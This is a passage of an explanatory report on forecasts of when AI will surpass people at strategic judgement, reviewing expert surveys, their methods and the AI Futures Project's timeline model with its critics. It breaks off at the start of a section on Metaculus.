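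Trials with real businesses have been small. In 2025 Anthropic had a version of Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and set prices, but it sold some goods below cost, let staff talk it into discounts and lost money. Newer models did better later that year, although people could still talk them into bad deals. In these trials the AI had a little authority, and its choices had real consequences. But the trials are already old for this field, and running an office shop tests common sense and firmness more than long-range strategy.

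### Who gets to decide

A machine can make strategic decisions only if an organisation gives it the authority, and Barak and Edelman expect most companies to keep AI as an adviser. An adviser can explain how selling a product at a loss should increase market share, and managers can check the reasoning and the result. A superhuman ten-year plan might have no short explanation, just as a chess program's decision to sacrifice its queen may depend on a vast number of possible continuations. The board would have to follow the plan for years before it saw any benefit. Boards already disagree about how well human chief executives are doing, so Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would accept such a plan on trust.

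An AI system meant only to advise can end up making the decisions. A manager who approves every recommendation has given up the decision, even if the company's rules still assign it to the manager. Csaszar and colleagues cite work by Camuffo and colleagues in which the design of an AI system affected whether people examined its advice critically or left the decision to it.

Some organisations already use AI forecasts when making decisions. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* in October 2026. Mantic, a British forecasting company, has customers who use its predictions in trading, and it has also worked for the British government. AI forecasts are easier to trust in trading because the results arrive quickly and a customer can stop after a few losses.

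Trust in a forecast is harder to maintain when the forecast is unwelcome and its result is years away. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. They gave estimates of 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. His movement had recently put much money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters were good at, and admitted that this looked bad. He may well be right, but a board could say the same about almost any major decision, since they tend to be unusual.

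Armed forces may face more pressure to hand over authority. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, the military theorist Zweibelson (2023) describes how people's role shrinks as weapons get faster. A person "in the loop" must approve an action before the machine takes it, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can step in as the machine acts by itself. For example, an air-defence system might shoot down rockets automatically but need a person's approval to fire at something as large as an aircraft. Eventually people may fall "off the loop" because they can't keep up.

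Zweibelson thought that AI able to match people at every task was decades away, if it was possible at all. But people could let machines make strategic decisions before the machines are better at them than people are. A commander might accept somewhat worse judgement from a machine if a human decision would come too late. The same reasoning could spread from air defence to strategy if an enemy's machines left leaders only minutes to respond. In a boardroom, where decisions can usually wait, machines might be better than people at strategy for years and still only give advice.

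## What surveys of experts have found

Tests of strategic ability give no date for when machines will surpass people, and dates calculated from computing power or self-improvement depend on poorly measured quantities, so researchers have also asked experts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 such surveys, the first from 1972. In a series that began in 2016, AI researchers first gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2061. By late 2024, that date had moved to 2042. But in the 2024 survey, the date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 56 years later than the date for every task.

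### From Michie to Müller and Bostrom

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. He asked how many years it would take to build computers with intelligence "at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) takes the answers from his graph: 1 per cent said 10 years, 17 per cent said 20, 19 per cent said 50 and 25 per cent said more than 50. These add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. Either way, if the rest gave no answer, the middle answer is 50 years, or about 2022. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of Michie's respondents said 50 years or more.

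Several later polls each covered only people at a single conference. In 2006 prominent AI researchers and some graduate students met at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of the 123 who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent said in more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said never. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2045 for AI that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The two groups' answers probably differed more because of who attended than because of what they knew about AI.

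Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, tried to survey a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, a much lower standard than later surveys used. Of the 549 people they surveyed, 170 (31 per cent) replied.

| Group | Replies | Median date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI |
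|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The overall date is ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' date, largely because 42 per cent of the replies came from people at the general-intelligence conferences, most of whom were already committed to building such machines. Toby Walsh made this criticism in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), noting that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts.

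### The AI Impacts surveys and the expert panel

AI Impacts began its series in 2016 with a larger and more uniform group. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted all 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and 352 replied. They used a stricter definition of HLMI, which the series still uses: machines must do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061.

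Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019. They received 524 replies and could use 296 of them for the forecasts. Their standard was lower, since machines had to outperform the median paid worker at only 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. The forecast date was still 2060, which suggests that the definition had little effect on researchers' answers. Zhang and colleagues also questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. For the 49 people whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but in such a small group the change could be due to chance.

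AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and got almost the same date as in 2016. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but this does not explain the change, because respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to everyone else (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The date moved another five years earlier, to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

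The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions the same people repeatedly, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Odds of AGI by 2040?* (Krohn, 2025) put the panel at more than 300 experts. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks and costs at most five times as much as the human. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80 per cent that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

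### Compared with thirty years

| Year asked | Replies (response rate) | What machines must do | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 polled | Match adult human intelligence | about 2022 | about 50 |
| 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Match a typical human in most professions | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 524 (20%) | Do 90% of economically relevant tasks better | 2060 | 41 |
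| 2022 | 738 | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 18 |
| 2026 | Standing panel | Outperform top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

The last column shows how many years away experts expected human-level AI to be. It would stay at thirty if they always expected it in thirty years, and fall by one each year if they kept to the same date. AI Impacts' respondents came close to keeping the same date between 2016 and 2022. The expected wait then fell by 14 years in little more than a year, and by another six before the end of 2024.

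In 2016, the claim that machines would surpass people at every task within thirty years was 15 years more optimistic than the combined forecast, but by December 2024 the same claim was 12 years more cautious than the forecast. Whether surveys support a thirty-year claim therefore depends on when it is made.

The panel's date is earlier than it would otherwise be because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by 0.8, its median estimate of the chance that this happens, removes the assumption. The chance of AGI is then 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, it reaches 50 per cent in about 2057, 31 years after the survey. None of the other surveys gives a date closer to thirty years away. The calculation is only approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different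 people.

Vinge's forecast gets less support because its range ends in 2030. The combined forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 16 per cent by 2030. Unlike the definition of HLMI, though, Vinge's forecast also counted enhanced humans and did not require machines to be cheap.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

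Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) there would be machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. People from the general-intelligence conferences put the chance within thirty years at 90 per cent, but the most-cited authors put it at 50 per cent.

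By these answers, superintelligence was less likely than HLMI to arrive within thirty years, because HLMI had to come first and leave enough time for the step to superintelligence. By the overall medians, HLMI had a chance of just over 50 per cent by 2042, and the step to superintelligence had at most a 75 per cent chance in the time remaining. Multiplying the two gives a chance of less than 40 per cent for superintelligence by 2042. For the most-cited authors, the same calculation gives less than 25 per cent.

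AI Impacts has asked a similar question about HLMI, a higher standard. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI. The median chance of this happening within thirty years of HLMI was 50 per cent in 2016 and 60 per cent in the later surveys. The forecast date for HLMI moved much earlier in 2023, but researchers did not become more confident that superintelligence would follow quickly.

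They were also divided over Good's argument. AI Impacts described a feedback loop that would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers expected AI agents to improve at programming and mathematics and gradually to become autonomous developers of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Surveys therefore provide little support for assuming that superintelligence would arrive at the same time as human-level AI.

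### How individual answers become one curve

A respondent to an AI Impacts survey gives only three points, for example a 10 per cent chance within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 60. The researchers fit a smooth curve to these points, from a family of curves called gamma distributions. The curve Fᵢ(t) gives person i's probability that HLMI arrives within t years. The researchers then average all the curves:

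F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The median date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

The method limits the influence of extreme answers without ignoring them. Suppose three researchers would each give even odds in 10, 20 and 90 years, and that their curves have a simple gamma form,

Fᵢ(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is that person's own median. The average curve reaches 50 per cent after about 23 years. If the third researcher changes 90 years to 900, it does so after 28 years, while a simple average of the three medians goes from 40 years to 310.

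Zhang and colleagues used a method that is even less sensitive to extreme answers. They took the median, across all respondents, of each of the two numbers that determine a gamma curve. In the example, this gives 20 years both times. On the actual 2016 answers, it gives 2058 instead of 2061. The method matters more at the ends of the forecast, because their combined curve is steeper and so gives lower probabilities to very early and very late dates.

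Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. For example, every gamma curve eventually approaches 100 per cent, so none can represent the view of a researcher who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that HLMI will never exist. AI Impacts recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years. Müller and Bostrom left such answers out and took the median of the dates people gave. The mean of those dates was 2081, 41 years later than the median, because a few people gave very distant dates.

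An average also does not show how opinions are distributed. A combined forecast of 10 per cent by 2027 could mean that everyone thought HLMI was unlikely by then, or that one researcher in ten was certain of it and the rest thought it impossible.

### Tasks, occupations and wording

AI Impacts asks some respondents about tasks and others about occupations. Those asked about occupations forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

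| Year asked | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap makes little logical sense. An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, they can do every occupation too. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date forecast for tasks.

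Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents asked about all occupations first had to consider four particular jobs and name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have thought about adoption despite the instructions, or may have included physical work only when they thought about occupations.

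Physical work doesn't seem to explain most of the inconsistency. Respondents in 2023 most often named computing and mathematical jobs as the last that machines would take over, followed by jobs in science. The 2016 survey showed the same inconsistency for a single job, AI researcher. Respondents who had studied in North America gave machines even odds of beating humans at every task within 74 years, but of replacing AI researchers only within about 124 years. AI research is one of those tasks, so the two forecasts can't both be right.

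The survey's forecasts also depend on how it asks for probabilities. Half of the respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving. The other half give the probability that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first group's forecast reached 50 per cent in 17 years and the second group's in 34. AI Impacts gives both versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 lies between 2040 and 2057. Even 34 years was less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, so wording alone doesn't explain the change between the two surveys.

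LEAP has also had problems with wording. In one question, panel members estimated what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average estimate for rapid progress by 2030 was 23 per cent, which the institute's report at first treated as a probability. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records the correction. The difference matters because an expert who was certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" would see no chance of a majority doing so. Another critic, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios assumed very fast progress.

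For the panel's question about AGI, members estimate the probability that most of them will agree it has arrived. A member who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks that colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045.

### Who replies

People who think the subject is confused may refuse to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The two pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did.

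AI Impacts has made more effort to limit this kind of bias. For its 2023 survey, it told researchers only that the topic was the future of AI progress and offered them $50 for about 16 minutes' work. Fewer than 8 per cent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. But this also means that most respondents had not studied the question closely. They were experts in AI research, and Grace and colleagues had no reason to think they were unusually good at forecasting.

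Researchers in industry were 61 per cent as likely to respond to the 2023 survey as the average researcher, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely. The number of citations made no clear difference to the dates people forecast, so the shortage of highly cited researchers probably matters little. The shortage of industry researchers may matter more. AI Impacts thought that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in its December 2024 survey, because they now publish less at the conferences where it finds people to survey. These staff see the newest models first, though they may also have an interest in predicting fast progress.

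Forecasts have also differed widely depending on where respondents studied. In 2016 those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. By 2023 respondents from Asia expected it only 11 years earlier than everyone else. Nobody has explained the 2016 gap, which should have been much smaller if technical knowledge determined the answers.

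### How much experts disagree

The median dates suggest more agreement than there is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 LEAP survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems by 2040. A quarter of them put it at about 81 per cent or higher, and another quarter at about 30 per cent or lower. The question is much clearer than one about AGI, so different definitions can explain little of this disagreement.

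Researchers don't seem to realise how much their forecasts for HLMI differ. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10 per cent answered "a lot".

Researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as AI that performs at the level of a well-trained human on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, but more than half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and the definition is easier to meet than LEAP's, so the poll does not show that experts in general made their forecasts two decades earlier after the spring.

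Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted AI progress in 2025 about equally well. These short-term results therefore don't settle which group's long-range forecasts to believe.

### Have experts been too cautious?

Experts have tended to underestimate AI's recent progress on tests. In late 2025 the median expert in LEAP expected the best AI system to score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that results on such tests had already exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

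The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon began to look too low even sooner. When the spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3.1 hours. The expert forecast almost exactly matches a doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours, which was METR's older estimate of the trend. Doubling every four months would give more than six hours by the end of the year.

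The experts were even more cautious about later years. They gave a 50 per cent chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80 per cent success by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings, so getting there in 2030 implies a doubling every 18 to 23 months. They would have needed a strong reason to expect such a slowdown, since they had assumed a doubling every seven months in their forecast for 2026.

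The AI Impacts surveys may contain similar errors. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper without further human help within 19 years, and that it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem within 27 years. AI systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and Claude now does a substantial part of Anthropic's research from start to finish, though under supervision. It isn't clear that either achievement meets the survey's requirement of no further human input, but the forecast dates of about 2042 and 2050 now look late.

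The dates for HLMI may not be wrong by the same amount, because experts can underestimate test scores and still be right that messy work will take decades. Their long-range dates also seem to have little connection with their forecasts for particular tasks. Between 2016 and 2019, the date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034 in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, while the date for HLMI hardly changed. Between 2022 and 2023, dates for 32 particular tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. If researchers had based the date for HLMI on the tasks they thought machines still had to master, the two would probably have moved together. The sudden change in 2023 may owe more to a general impression that AI was advancing fast.

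### What surveys asked about strategy

None of these surveys included a question about when machines would surpass people in strategic judgement. The nearest question in the 2023 survey was when AI could beat the best human players of StarCraft II at least half the time, given only a video of the screen. The question's description of the game includes "long term strategic play", such as preparing and hiding a surprise attack. Other questions covered playing Go after no more practice games than a human professional has played, and winning the World Series of Poker. Because these are all games, the answers provide little evidence about strategic judgement in companies or wars.

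Respondents could bring up strategy themselves when they named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. The management category includes restaurant managers as well as chief executives. AI researchers seem to think that strategists will keep their jobs for a long time, but they more often said this about occupations like their own.

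The definitions include strategy to different degrees. HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys covers every task, including strategy. LEAP's AGI has to outperform top professionals in every non-physical occupation, including chief executives, but on only 90 per cent of their tasks. Big strategic decisions could fall within the remaining 10 per cent, so a machine that wrote a chief executive's reports and prepared the budget, but couldn't be trusted to decide whether to build a chip factory, might still count as AGI.

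LEAP also asked whether AI would make people better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Fifty-eight per cent of the experts expected people to get better, compared with 37 per cent of the public. The question is about how AI's advice affects human judgement, so the answers don't show whether respondents expected machines to become better strategists than people.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes what foreign-policy experts expected by 2035. They answered questions about who would control the most advanced AI and how governments would regulate it, and they disagreed about almost everything. The survey left out the question of when machines might outperform humans at strategic judgement, even though its respondents study strategy for a living.

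## Forecast models, prediction platforms and statements from AI laboratories

Most researchers who answer surveys have not closely studied when human-level AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, specialises in the question. In November 2026 its members concluded that AI would probably take over all AI research in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Some people at the AI laboratories give similar dates, but forecasters on Metaculus and several of the group's critics expect later ones.

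### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the automation of AI research many times with different assumptions. It has three stages, each ending in a milestone.

| Stage | Milestone | What people can measure | What the forecasters have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Automated Coder: a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code | Time horizons, company revenue, and roughly how much AI speeds up programmers | What level of these amounts to full automation, and whether the trends will steepen |
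| Automating research taste | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | A few early tests of research decisions | How fast AI's taste improves and how much good taste is worth |
| Rapid improvement | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence | Almost nothing yet | How fast new ideas get harder to find, and whether skill at AI research carries over to other work |

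The forecasters first estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon to a length they thought would amount to full automation. They then adjusted the estimate for slower growth in compute and staff, AI speeding up its own development, and each doubling of the horizon being easier than the last.

METR measures the horizon, but the length that would count as full automation is a guess. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years to one, at 80 per cent reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He estimated that the horizon doubled every four months, so this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The longest measured horizon at that reliability was then 1.5 hours. At a steady doubling rate, it would reach a working year in autumn 2029,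 but Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, more than a year earlier, because he assumed that progress would speed up.

That assumption can affect the forecast more than the data do. If the next doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whether it starts at one minute or one day.

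In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to a different method, which extends the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. If u is the speed-up now, U the speed-up that would mark full automation, and D the doubling time of u − 1, the wait is

t = D · log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling every five months and a required speed-up of 20. Those estimates put the date 21 months away, in May 2028. But estimates of the present speed-up vary widely. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

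The forecasters also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. In the full model, all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. However, he chose the parameters for each method himself, which weakens the agreement as evidence. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he and his colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

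In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, which here includes choosing experiments and learning from their results. Faster coding helps little once a laboratory runs short of compute for experiments, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. Eli Lifland, another member of the project, estimated in August that top researchers' taste is worth about four times as much as the median researcher's. He raised the estimate from 3.7 because of unpublished tests by P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 apparently matched human experts. Those tests covered only questions with checkable answers.

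The third stage depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, a comparison similar to that between λ and β in the earlier growth model. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Otherwise progress slows until the laboratory gets more chips. The simulations of December 2025 ranged from a takeoff lasting a few months to an initial acceleration that died out. Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and 60 per cent within three.

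The definition of superintelligence adds uncertainty. The project requires the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Suppose the best person is worth four median professionals. If the gap is measured as a difference, superintelligence has to be worth ten median professionals, since 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. If it is measured as a ratio, the figure is 64, since 4 × 4² = 64. Chalmers had the same difficulty with proportionate gains in intelligence, which depend on the scale used.

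The model includes strategic judgement outside AI research only in this last stage. The forecasters call their translation from research ability to general ability "very rough", so the model's date for automated AI research is better supported than its date for superhuman strategy.

### AI 2027 and the longer forecasts

The project became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan asked Lifland whether readers should take the scenario as a forecast. Lifland said that the team had tried to get the main points right, including the date, and had then filled in details that were individually unlikely.

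The date was close to the team's mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the years by which they thought the event more likely than not, were later. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post and helped write the scenario, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

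The mode of a forecast can be much earlier than its median when the forecast has a long tail. In December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50 per cent by mid-2032 and 90 per cent by 2085. The later half of his probability was spread over so many decades that any single year in the 2040s was less likely than a year in the late 2020s, although arrival in the 2040s was still quite possible.

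| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it fully automated coding. New data caused little of the change. In January 2026 the press reported the new dates as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relayed a *Guardian* article that gave 2034 as the new forecast for superintelligence. In it, Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*,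 said many people had pushed their dates back because AI's performance was so uneven. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had likewise substantially lowered its estimate of the chance of AGI before 2029.

The retreat was brief, as coding agents improved faster over the winter than the forecasters expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave a preliminary estimate that by July progress was running at about 75 per cent of the scenario's pace.

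For the August forecasts and all later ones, the forecasters also agreed to assume development "as fast as is technically feasible". Previously, some had predicted what would actually happen, while others had assumed that no government would intervene. The new assumption may therefore account for part of any difference between forecasts made before and after the change.

### How one assessment moved the dates

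On 10 November, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled and that AI caused most of the acceleration, the project issued new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters now all expected an SAR in 2027, and their estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. They assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in both forecasts.

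Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was below 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. They reckoned that the speed-up was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz noted that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

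They then estimated the arrival of an SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the growing benefit of each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
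| Keeping only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods agree on 2027, but they are not independent, because nearly all rely on Anthropic's data, its staff's reports or METR's reading of both. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, or if METR misjudged how much of the acceleration AI caused, most of the dates would be too early. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 times or 3 times. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, its effect would be about 1.2 times in the first case and more than 2 times in the second, instead of 1.7 times.

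A surprising measurement also has to be weighed against the reasons it was surprising. To raise the probability of the large acceleration from 4 to 50 per cent, the evidence must be 24 times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it is not. If METR had an 80 per cent chance of reporting a result like this when AI's effect really was that large, and a 10 per cent chance when it was smaller, the result would raise the probability from 4 to 25 per cent. Lifland and colleagues could reasonably reply that the 4 per cent came from a model they no longer trust, but that also weakens the February 2027 date, which comes from the few simulations in the same model that happened to match.

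In the typical simulation that matched November, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Evidence from the laboratories on this is mixed. Anthropic's tests favoured Claude's research decisions, but OpenAI's staff still rated their own above AI's. When Lifland and colleagues also required AI's effect to have been only 1.2 in May, the simulations gave later dates, because the acceleration had grown more slowly in those runs than in most of the runs that matched November alone.

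The December model's builders looked for reasons it had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. They had moved their forecast for full coding automation years later because they expected less help from AI along the way. By November, METR was reporting more help than they had thought plausible.

### Objections to the model

A computational physicist who went through the code of the original 2025 model thought its structure had little empirical support. He objected most to the steepening curve. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, could fit METR's data closely, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Because both fit, the forecast depended on which curve the forecasters found more plausible.

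Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and promised changes. According to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a revision in May 2025 delayed the medians of two of his models by two years, from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030. The December model was more thorough but still depended on the steepening. When a reader switched the steepening off, the model did not forecast an Automated Coder until 2042.

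The project's defence is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point, which a steady exponential never does. This is a good argument that the curve will steepen some day, but it gives no reason to expect the steepening to start in the next few years. The forecasters seem to have recognised this problem. They added the methods based on programmers' speed-up and revenue partly because people disagreed so much about the shape of the horizon trend.

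Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, made a different objection. Time and new evidence had made him less comfortable with his earlier support for METR's findings. METR assessed the automation of AI research, so its findings support an early SAR at most. Going from an SAR to TED-AI may require data from other fields, and METR did not study whether AI could get that data. METR's findings therefore should not change the mind of someone who already expected progress to stall at that point.

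Tadepalli's objection matters a great deal for strategy. An SAR could run thousands of experiments on its own training overnight, but it would still have few examples of how a rival chip maker reacts to a new factory. Lifland and colleagues assume that a system good enough to automate AI research can overcome such shortages. Nobody has tested this assumption, and most of the disagreement about TED-AI in 2027 is about whether it is true.

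He also thinks that some of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's growing supply of compute for experiments, a cause METR had not ruled out. If experiments account for more of the gain than METR thought, AI contributed less, and extrapolating AI's contribution into 2027 gives dates that are too early.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50 per cent, though "not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people overreacted in November because they had ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Someone who had followed those statements had less to learn from METR and less reason to change their views suddenly. In *AI #194*, he advised readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for reaching 2029 with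 the world looking mostly normal.

### Metaculus

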